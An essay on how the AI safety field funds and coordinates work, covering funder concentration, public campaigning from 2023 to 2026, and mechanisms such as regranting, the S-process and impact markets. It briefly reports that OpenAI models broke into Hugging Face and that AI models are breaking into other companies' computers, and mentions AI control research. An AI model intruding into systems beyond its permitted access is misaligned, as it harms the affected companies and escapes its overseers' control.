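Transformer relies on interviews and examples. It makes a good case that much of the field's work gets little independent review, but doesn't compare the results of that work with those of better-reviewed work or estimate how many good ideas the field has missed.

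### AI ethics and the condition of entry

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the complaints that they and AI safety researchers have about each other. Ethics researchers say that safety researchers come from a narrow range of elite backgrounds, disregard ethics researchers' expertise and draw money away from work on present harms. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss catastrophic risks without good arguments and punish people for raising them. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes, and that many people fit neither camp.

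One root of the dispute may be how likely each side thinks it is that humans will be unable to control AI. If a funder exists to prevent a catastrophe caused by such AI and an applicant thinks one is practically impossible, they disagree about what the money is for. Rejecting her application isn't suppression, because the funder is declining to support work outside its purpose.

The case is different when a project would serve both aims. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told McLean that preventing a language model from saying toxic things is a great test of alignment methods. He also said that both sides want independent audits of AI systems. An expert on discrimination might be an excellent auditor even if she thinks talk of extinction is silly. A funder that turned her down for that opinion would be failing to judge her on her work. There is no record of how often this happens.

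### Where today's research directions came from

A history of the field posted on LessWrong in 2026 collects 323 dated events from 18 research directions, beginning in 2005. It omits rejected proposals, so it can't show what the field lost, but it does show how some of the successful directions began.

Several approaches to AI safety started without help from Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. Work on humanity's long-term risks and on the theory of rational agents began around 2005, a decade before Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback developed from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others. AI companies adopted it as a standard way to train their chatbots, and a search for related papers finds 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Mechanistic interpretability took shape in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues published the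 *Circuits* series in an online journal. Anthropic continued the work from 2021, and the interpretability company Goodfire later raised $50 million from investors.

But these pioneers weren't exactly outsiders. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. Its support for Redwood Research is a clearer example of how new directions can get funded. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, before the group had a formal plan for its work on *AI control*. By 2023 Redwood had set out a research programme on the subject, which looks for ways to stop AI systems doing damage even if they are trying to. Such grants let researchers follow an unexpected idea without a committee's approval, although the funder has to trust them first.

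Olah's approach, mechanistic interpretability, had few supporters in 2020, but some critics now see it as an orthodoxy that gets too much money. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for it misguided and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Google DeepMind scaled back some of its work in the area in late 2025.

### One direction that found money and one that didn't

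Testing models for dangerous abilities went from a marginal activity to government policy in about two years. In 2022 Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, which later became the independent nonprofit METR. Hobbhahn's Apollo Research and the British and American safety institutes followed in 2023. The LessWrong history lists no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024, but about $97 million by the end of 2025. About $76 million of this came from Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Another $10 million came from Schmidt Sciences, $9.2 million from the AI companies' joint safety fund, and $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

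These figures are rough. Canada's and Australia's are multi-year budgets for whole institutes that do more than test models. The list also leaves out a lot of private money, since it has only 79 grants of all kinds, while Coefficient Giving alone made more than 200 for technical safety in 2025. The order of events is more reliable, and it suggests that governments became interested after ChatGPT and found a few small groups already doing the work they needed.

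The people who started those groups were well connected. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. According to Transformer, he is now head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The history of evaluations therefore shows that the field can adopt a new direction quickly, but not that someone without such connections could have introduced it.

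The opposite happened to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal rational agent would reason and decide. MIRI made it its main work in 2013. It was central while the field was tiny but marginal after large sums arrived. The LessWrong history puts MIRI's budget at about $7.5 million a year and lists 2024 grants from Open Philanthropy to MIRI, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety totaling only about $3.8 million. That same year, MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

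Theoretical and strategic work made up 67% of the history's events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards. Its share fell mainly because the rest of the field grew. The number of theoretical and strategic events was about six in the first period and five in the second.

Competent people do seem to have judged this approach and found it weak. Two of McLean's interviewees criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models of agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought earlier purely theoretical projects hadn't worked very well and expected the same of current ones, including Wentworth's. Hubinger defended MIRI on the ground that it did much of this work before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on. But he now thinks the best research is all empirical, so even his defence gives funders little reason to pay for more theory today.

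The verdict isn't quite complete, because McLean couldn't interview anyone from MIRI and MIRI kept some of its results secret. Cotra took the secrecy as a sign that the results weren't very good. Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the results, so MIRI is partly responsible if reviewers underrated its work.

### Funders who pay their critics

Funders have supported outside academics and their own critics. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley in 2016, and $55 million in 2019 to start a technology and security centre at Georgetown University. It also put $5 million into a $20 million research programme run by the US National Science Foundation, which has its own reviewers. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, whose essay complained about the field's close ties to a few donors. Moskovitz also gives through Habryka's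 platform, although Habryka has publicly criticised his grants.

These examples make it hard to believe that the largest funder punishes all criticism, but they are weaker evidence that it supports heterodox research, because Russell already took the risks of AI seriously and a critical essay costs a funder very little. A harder test is whether a funder will pay for research that could show its main strategy is mistaken, and keep paying if early results count against that strategy.

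Nobody can reasonably ask a funder to support every project it considers bad. One participant in the discussion of Cremer and Kemp's paper pointed out that it is hard to tell bad work from work one dislikes because one disagrees with it, and that having more funders wouldn't solve this problem. But repeated rejection would be better evidence that a researcher's work was poor if there were more funders and they deferred to each other less.

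## Public campaigning about AI risk: a test of the cautious norm

Many experienced people in AI safety spent years advising against public campaigning. Some people campaigned anyway in 2023, so those fears can now be compared with what happened. The comparison is rough because nobody knows what would have happened without the campaigns, but hardly any of the field's other warnings have been tested even this much.

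### What people feared

Before 2023 the field mostly talked to specialists. MIRI says it aimed its own outreach at people who might do relevant technical work. *Alignment is hard communicating that is harder*, a forum post written when, by its account, the news never covered AI safety, describes a rough "EA consensus" that speaking bluntly to the public would cause "social havoc". *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, part of a guide for newcomers, attributes this caution to fear of making a bad impression and attracting "badly aimed mass attention", but adds that the community was possibly too cautious.

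According to Transformer, people worked quietly partly to avoid attention that might set off a race towards superintelligence. They had some reason to worry, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

An essay on the EA Forum explained how a warning about AI could backfire. It is easier to see that AI will be powerful than to see why building it quickly is dangerous, so a campaigner may convince an official only of the first point, and the official may conclude that his own country should build it first. The author claimed to have seen this happen several times but gave no examples. The author still wanted people to spread the message, in enough detail that listeners could defend it in an argument.

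In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people around her had dismissed the idea for years, and she agreed with another writer that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on discussing it. Some of them thought a slowdown would hold back American and careful companies and let reckless ones take the lead. Others thought worldwide agreement was hopeless, or didn't want to turn against friends at AI companies whose goodwill might help safety.

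Grace took these three objections from Scott Alexander's essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. Alexander later complained that people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI, when he had meant to survey other people's opinions. Grace answered the objections by arguing that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering, and that slowing AI could mean something as ordinary as companies agreeing on when to pause.

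In 2023, after warnings about AI risk had reached the news, a post on the EA Forum argued that they might have been "too successful too soon". Its author thought AI that could cause extinction was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Leaders would then be harder to convince just as the danger approached. The author advised campaigners to admit how uncertain the timing was, and not to antagonise AI ethics researchers, who might look right in five years. But the author didn't say that raising the alarm had been wrong, and thought it might prove necessary. A commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would call the warnings a false alarm, and the author agreed that this was a strong counter-argument.

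Other people worried that campaigning would damage relationships. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause in AI development, wrote in 2023 that people had told her many times campaigners would make AI companies less willing to cooperate with safety researchers. Some also thought uncouth newcomers would upset diplomatic relationships in Washington. Elmore doubted this but took the risk of polarisation seriously. If Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight.

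### The first letters and the first protests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a TIME magazine article the same month, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to MIRI, the article was the most-visited page on TIME's website for a week. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

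Yudkowsky needed only an editor's agreement to publish his article, so publishing it is the sort of action the unilateralist's curse describes. The one-sentence statement, by contrast, was of little use unless many prominent people accepted its wording. Seeking their signatures was a kind of consultation, though it left out people who were never asked to sign.

MIRI then made policy and communications its main work. It had found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected, and MIRI (2024) announced the aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. One of its staff publicly disagreed. She thought MIRI was better at research and would achieve more over the next few years by influencing AI companies and building scientific agreement than by hoping for regulation.

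MIRI (2024) also admitted that it didn't know how many of its research funders would pay for the new work. MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It could evidently afford to change direction before looking for money, which most new groups can't.

Elmore had much less, and in 2023 she was raising money for her own salary and very little else. She saw it as an advantage of protests that they depend more on people's time than on money. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, jacobjacob brought her together with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Both had attended a protest that September at Meta's San Francisco building against releasing AI models that nobody could later withdraw.

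Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, seems to have stayed away from much of this. In one forum exchange, a participant said that it didn't appear to be funding some of the main advocacy groups and that people didn't know why. A staff member, speaking personally, agreed that the organization had published less of its thinking on the subject than would be ideal. Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons, but without knowing them, campaigners couldn't respond or adjust their plans.

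### Hunger strikes and a small crowd

By 2025 some campaigners had become more confrontational. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports hunger strikes in the Bay Area, Britain and India. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he had found a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. Several groups, including PauseAI, forbid their members to break the law. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

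The movement also gained some institutional support. In September 2025 Leicht complained, without giving sums, that the push to build it was well funded and that MATS had started steering young people towards it. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trained people to make videos about AI risk. One of its fellows, Trazzi, later organised the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

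Quieter campaigns sometimes achieved more. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures. The team did this by talking about extinction, although the same essay argues that this is the wrong theme for getting the public to act. A message that persuades legislators in meetings may therefore not work in leaflets for the public.

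### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees had already organised in June 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about the risks of their companies' work (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, was much larger. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it within about a day, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier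 of automated AI development".

The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for preparation, not a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi says he thinks so many senior people signed because the organisers limited the request in this way, avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, objected to this vagueness. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that nobody would describe a bridge as promising better commutes if experts disagreed in the same way about whether it would collapse.

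The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. According to a count that Zvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening. Many of the others may never have been asked.

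Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. It's less clear who paid for it or what it cost. The record on consultation is better than for any protest, because people who might have objected had to agree to the text before signing. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

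The timing also helped, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. No one can say how many people would have signed the same letter a month earlier.

### Which fears came true

Of the reasons for caution, the fear of a false alarm has held up worst so far. Three years after the first letters, AI models are breaking into other companies' computers, and the people building them are asking for ways to slow down. The commenter who expected AI to keep impressing people was right. But the false-alarm scenario was set in 2028 and assumed that the real danger was over a decade away, so it could still come true in a weaker form. For example, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book,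 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, will look like a false alarm if someone builds superintelligent AI and nobody dies.

Polarisation has been milder than Elmore feared. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht gives much of the credit to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and says that PauseAI's part was tiny by comparison. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI's offices in February 2026 to talk to Yudkowsky and Soares. AI has become political, but suspicion of the industry is common in both parties. Political support for the safety community itself is less secure. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as barely to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil".

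AI companies haven't clearly stopped cooperating with safety advocates. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes candidates who want more regulation. Transformer initially reported that the network started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. A later article says it has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. Any of these figures is far more than the protest groups are known to have. Campaigners may have provoked some of this spending, but the industry faced new laws in several states, which gave it enough reason to spend anyway.

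The record on legislation provides little evidence about the effects of protest. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 came mainly from work inside government. Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Both reversals have obvious explanations unrelated to protest. In 2026 the Trump administration suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and delayed the full release of an OpenAI model because officials worried about what the models could do.

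The evidence of influence is clearer for the employees' letter. Less than six weeks after it appeared, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI wrote an open letter urging AI companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They repeated the phrase "pace the frontier", but they had been regulating AI before the employees wrote their letter and may have borrowed only the vocabulary.

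The earlier warnings had mostly left out the harm that did occur, which was a violent attack. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. The messages show that he had been in contact with the group but don't show that it encouraged him, and he could have met the same ideas in a bestselling book. Still, people who worried about being associated with extremists can now cite the attack as an example.

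Some safety organisations had already been trying to prevent such associations. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

### How much the campaigns changed opinion

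Polls are the best evidence on public opinion, and they suggest that campaigners found support more than they created it.

| When and where | What people thought | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, the week after the March 2023 letter | Supported a pause in AI research | 58–61% (51% in a repeat of the poll) |
| United States, August 2023 | Worried about extinction from machine intelligence | 76% |
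| United States, late August 2023 | Supported a six-month pause | 58% |
| Britain, 2023 | Would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation | 62% |
| Britain, 2025 | The same | 72% |

More than half of Americans supported a pause within a week of the first letter, when most had probably never heard a campaigner speak. Support barely changed over the following summer. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, so these figures don't measure how many people would base their vote on the issue.

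Opinion has since turned further against AI. In a 2026 NBC News poll, voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. If campaigns about extinction had driven the change, extinction would probably rank higher. Jobs, deepfakes, data centres and people's own experience of chatbots are more likely causes.

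In experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is some evidence against AI ethics researchers' long-standing claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the best current case for restraint, though he doesn't think the public should be ignored. He thinks politicians already take the public's unease about AI seriously because it looks spontaneous, and that a movement built by AI safety funders would make them take it less seriously.

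Suppose a senator thinks there is an even chance that voters broadly oppose a bill, and then her office receives five thousand calls against it. If that many calls come in 60% of the time when voters do oppose the bill and 10% of the time when they don't, she should now be 86% sure that they do. But if she learns that a well-funded group can generate that many calls half the time, whatever voters think, she should be only 59% sure. The callers may be just as sincere in both cases, but in the second she has less reason to believe that millions of others agree with them.

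Leicht's second argument is that a movement would struggle to change its demands as expert opinion changes. Experts keep changing their minds about which policies would help because the technology keeps changing. A movement formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on computing power, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. A fall in extinction risk would not be visible in this way, so the movement's members would treat a change of policy as a betrayal.

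They would also have joined for other reasons, such as dislike of big technology companies or fear for their jobs. Those causes are easier to explain and have more supporters, and Leicht expects them to take over the movement. Safety organisations that share the movement's funders would then get the blame for whatever it did. He accepts that radical groups can benefit moderate ones, but only when outsiders can tell them apart.

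He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for laws against child sexual abuse material. He advises funders to dissociate themselves "very clearly" from movement-building, and tells established organisations and training programmes to keep out of it.

### The case for a broad coalition

Transformer's essay on "normies", meaning people outside the field, starts from the same public unease and reaches the opposite conclusion. It mainly argues that somebody will organise these people whether or not the safety community does. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will legislate on AI and that the constituencies that take part will shape the result. If people worried about extinction stay away, the law will address other concerns.

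On this view, the quiet strategy has already been tried without lasting success. Experts with good contacts won an executive order, but the next president cancelled it. Safety advocates will never have as much money as the industry, so they need allies with votes, and workers and customers who can put pressure on companies directly. The public ranks existential risk last among its concerns, so the issue has the best chance of getting political attention as part of a coalition. The essay adds that people who are angry about AI may be less likely to turn to violence if they can join a peaceful movement. It points out that decades of warnings about climate change haven't made violence against oil executives common.

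Campaigners also have an answer to Leicht's point about changing demands. Elmore argued that "pause until it is safe" is hard to misunderstand and doesn't depend on a technical threshold that will soon be out of date. Legislators can work out the details, as they do with other laws. PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they accept this one demand.

Whether a coalition would hold together is much less certain. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says that climate groups with very different methods cooperate because they all want to limit warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such common aim. Success can also take longer than many people in AI safety think they have. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, but British abolitionists needed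 twenty years to get a law against the slave trade.

Leicht is right that a movement funded by AI safety money would look artificial and that it would be hard to keep extinction at its centre. But his best example, the Senate vote, also supports the other side. Bannon and Blackburn brought the public's unease to 99 senators for their own reasons, and next time they may want something that safety researchers consider useless.

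Leicht's advice to funders also has a drawback he doesn't discuss. If funders, training programmes and policy groups all keep their distance, a campaigner has no money, recruits or allies inside the field, which amounts to a soft veto. Leicht at least gives his reasons in public, so campaigners can answer them. But Trazzi didn't need funding to fast for a week. The advice will mostly stop people who depend on the field's approval, who are probably the ones who would have listened to its other warnings.

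The employees' letter suggests a position between the two. It was a public campaign, but its signatories spoke for themselves about their own work, and Encode, which Leicht holds up as a model, helped organise it.

### Did restraint help?

By holding back from public campaigning, the field lost time to prepare for it. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* asks why nobody had trained spokespeople or written explanations for ordinary readers before the spring of 2023. It doesn't argue that anyone should have campaigned earlier. This preparation carries almost none of the risks that people feared, since nobody outside the field has to see it, but the advice against campaigning seems to have discouraged preparation too.

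It is harder to argue that the campaigns started years too late. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, much of the public might have found the subject absurd. Grace described the taboo on slowing AI that December, and the first letter came out three months later. But MIRI's surprise at the letter's reception suggests that people in the field had been too pessimistic about the public, and a few inexpensive tests could have shown this.

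There is no clear example of a harm that restraint prevented. It may have spared people in the field some years of being seen as cranks, but nobody can show that. Caution about mass campaigns did nothing to stop a bestselling book and private introductions to investors from spreading interest in racing to build AI, the harm that people feared most.

The more specific warnings have held up better. Campaigners who admit uncertainty, choose their words carefully and keep well away from violence have run into less trouble than those who don't, and the organisers of the employees' letter did most of this. From March 2023, staying silent no longer protected anyone, because the public had by then formed a first impression of AI risk from the people willing to talk, and cautious people who kept quiet after that were leaving the subject to less cautious ones.

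## Ways to coordinate without giving anyone a veto

Yudkowsky could publish his TIME article without the field's money or permission, but one refusal may end the project of an organiser who needs money, staff or introductions. Several ways of coordinating would make her less dependent on one person. They differ in who can stop a project, how independently the people judging it form their opinions, how long a decision takes and what she can do after a refusal.

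### Advice in writing

The simplest change is for advisers to give their reasons in writing. An adviser who expects a plan to cause harm describes the harm, how it would happen, and what change to the plan would resolve her objection. The organiser replies and then makes her own decision. This need not take more than a week, and the advisers' opinions stay fairly independent if each writes before reading the others'.

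Written reasons also help the next person with the same idea. But an organiser can ignore advice, so it is a weak protection against projects that could do great harm.

### Review for hazardous projects only

The field could adopt a stronger rule for a short, published list of hazardous steps, such as a first approach to a national government or the release of dangerous technical details. Projects that involve none of these steps would go ahead without review. If a project involved one, a small group of reviewers would have a fixed time, perhaps fourteen days, to object in writing. The project would stop only if most of them objected, and the organiser would treat a single objection as advice.

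In the earlier example of a hundred proposals, reviewing everything was worthwhile only if each harmful project did more than 8.4 units of harm, compared with 2 units of benefit from a good one. Suppose the list of hazards flags eight of the ten harmful proposals for review but only seven of the ninety good ones, and the reviewers are no more accurate than before. Review now loses 3.9 units of benefit instead of 50.4, and stops 4.8 harmful projects on average instead of 6. It is worthwhile if each harmful project does more than 0.8 units of harm, and reviewing everything would be better only if each did more than about 39. The gain depends entirely on choosing the right hazards. If the list flagged good and harmful proposals at the same rate, the break-even point would return to 8.4.

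The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel of nine outside organisations is a partial example. The panel has no veto, but the company that administers the fund can refuse to process a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026).

The company usually tells the fund's evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but keeps each organisation's response confidential so that members can speak freely. An applicant with four negative opinions therefore has nothing specific to answer. The company could fix this by sending her the reasons without the names. Five of the nine members are anonymous, and three of the four named ones (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were recommended for SFF money in 2025. They know the field well but may be judging their competitors.

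### Regranting

In *regranting*, a donor gives several people a budget each, and any of them can make a grant without asking the others. Manifund, a platform where founders post proposals publicly, has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. Manifund can pay out within days, and if one regrantor turns an applicant down, the applicant can ask another.

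Regrantors usually explain their grants publicly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship because he thought existing funders had overlooked it rather than rejected it for a good reason. In April 2025 two other regrantors gave $15,000 to Coordinal Research, which later asked Coefficient for $1 million without success. Regrants can help a small project but can't replace a grant of that size.

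Manifund and its donors still choose who gets a budget, and regrantors influence one another. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus, a new research group, and two other regrantors then added money because he had endorsed it. Four regrantors backed Timaeus in all, but their support is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would have been.

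Timaeus is also the main success in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). It received $143,000 from regrantors in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution, to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund calculates that if its grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it says the whole programme has cost. This mostly shows that Manifund's regrantors found something the largest funder later liked, which takes skill but isn't the same as making AI safer. Some of the smaller examples are more convincing. A regrantor paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks' research on AI consciousness when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which did a welfare evaluation of one of Anthropic's models.

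Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because a small number of grants do most of the good. This would be fair if the worst grants merely achieved nothing, but a list of successes would leave out any of the 331 that did serious harm.

That possibility is the main objection to decentralised funding. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when several newspapers hold the same damaging information, any one of them can make it public. Funders who can each approve a grant alone are in the same position. In 2025 Manifund had 13 regrantors. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, as in the earlier model, and they judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it.

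Most regrants pay for things like software and conference travel, where a mistake wastes only a little money. But in October 2025 one regrantor put $10,000 into a "targeted persuasion campaign" for an AI treaty between the United States and China. The campaign may have been a good idea, but waiting a week for other opinions would have been worthwhile.

Manifund could require a quorum of regrantors to approve grants like this. The chance of funding the harmful project would fall to 63% if two of the 13 had to approve it, and to 4% if five did. A project as beneficial as this one is harmful would still almost certainly be funded, because each regrantor has an 84% chance of approving it. With a quorum of five, the other eight could all oppose a grant without stopping it. But these figures assume that all 13 read the proposal and judge it independently, which is too much work for small grants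 such as conference tickets.

### The S-process

SFF uses a more elaborate method, called the S-process (short for "simulation process"), to combine several people's judgements. Its main steps are:

1. About 40 people called Speculators read applications as they arrive. Each has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and a grant from any one of them guarantees the applicant a place in the next round.
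2. A smaller group of evaluators, called Recommenders, at least skims every application that got such a grant. They can also add others, but rarely do.
3. For each applicant, a Recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do, how much money would be useful at all, and how the value falls in between. The Recommenders discuss their figures and revise them.
4. The funder states how much he values letting each Recommender direct more of his money.
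5. Software uses all these figures to simulate many ways of delegating the decision, and produces a recommended amount for each applicant.
6. The funder makes final adjustments, and the company that runs the process decides which grants to handle.

A simplified version shows why the result differs from a vote. Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts three Recommenders equally. They take turns allocating $50,000 at a time, each choosing the project where she thinks it will do the most good. The table shows how much each Recommender values the first, second and third $50,000 for each project.

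| Recommender | Course | Research group | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 8, 5, 1 | 9, 7, 3 | −8, −8, −8 |
| Chloe | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 9, 8, 4 |

Ana gives her first $50,000 to the course. Ben now values additional money for the course at only 5, so he picks the research group, and Chloe picks the film. They make the same choices in the second turn, so each project gets $100,000. If the funder averaged their values instead, the course and the research group would get $150,000 each and the film would get nothing. Taking turns lets Chloe fund a film that Ana thinks is useless, which is good for unorthodox projects, but it also lets her fund the film even though Ben thinks it will do harm.

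The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process designed to favour grants that at least one Recommender is excited about. The results in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) fit that description. Twelve Recommenders worked in three tracks, and 33 of the 88 grants had support from only one track. These grants were mostly small, adding up to about $5.5 million of the $34.3 million total. AI Safety Camp, for instance, got its entire $200,000 from the track concerned with freedom. The other tracks didn't necessarily oppose these grants, since they may have preferred other uses for their money.

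SFF has also added an imaginary Recommender based on the average of everyone's values, which would therefore not fund Chloe's film. SFF allocated about 10% of the money this way in 2025 and 16% in 2026, which is enough to reduce the enthusiasts' influence but not to overrule them.

But the S-process doesn't remove every veto. Veto power already appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*, and the funder and the company can each still say no. The process is also slow, with each round taking six to eight months, although most groups that get a Speculator's grant have the money within a month of its approval. SFF tells rejected applicants they can reapply and will probably face different Recommenders, but it doesn't advise them on other funders.

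The amounts are large by the field's standards. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of that year's money went to AI. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that SFF recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round. The freedom track accounted for $31.2 million of this, although SFF had expected $2–4 million. Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar process, hopes to hold a round every month and decide within two or three weeks, but by 1 November it hadn't published the results of its first. These methods can distribute a lot of money, but it's unclear whether they choose better projects, because neither fund seems to have compared how its grantees and rejected applicants did.

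### Paying for success afterwards

Lightcone Commons lets some people make immediate grants and repays them if the next round funds the same project. This rewards them for recognising early what others will later value. An *impact market* offers a similar reward to private investors. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares it to venture capital. A founder sells shares in a planned charitable project, and if it succeeds, a foundation buys the investors' shares for what the results are worth. The founder doesn't have to convince a grantmaker in advance, and anyone willing to risk the money can back her.

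In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a post listed under the EA Forum's *Accidental harm* topic, Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt object that investors in such a market would profit from success without paying for harm. For example, the project from the discussion of pilots is equally likely to be worth +10 or −15 to the world. If a foundation pays $50,000 per unit of good, the shares will sell for $500,000 if the project goes well. If it goes badly, they will sell for nothing, but investors won't have to pay for the harm, which would come to $750,000 at the same rate. The shares are therefore worth $250,000 on average, so an investor will be willing to pay $100,000 for them, even though the project does more harm than good on average.

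Critics added that the projects that exist only because of an impact market are the ones every ordinary funder turned down, so they are unusually likely to be harmful. Funders also turn down good projects when they lack staff or money, which weakens this objection. A defender pointed out that investors in ordinary start-ups don't pay for all the harm they cause either. That's true, but impact markets are supposed to reward what is good for the world, so ignoring harm is a more serious fault in them.

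Betting against a bad project might not stop it. Someone could fund opposing work, but it is hard to say what work would undo a clumsy outreach campaign.

One proposed safeguard is for foundations to pay no more than a project's expected value at the time it began. The project in the example had an expected value of −2.5, so its investors would get nothing even if it succeeded. But a foundation would have to ignore that success when setting a price, and investors need only one foundation to overvalue the project. If each of ten possible buyers has a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The unilateralist's curse would then apply to the people who pay for projects later instead of the people who start them.

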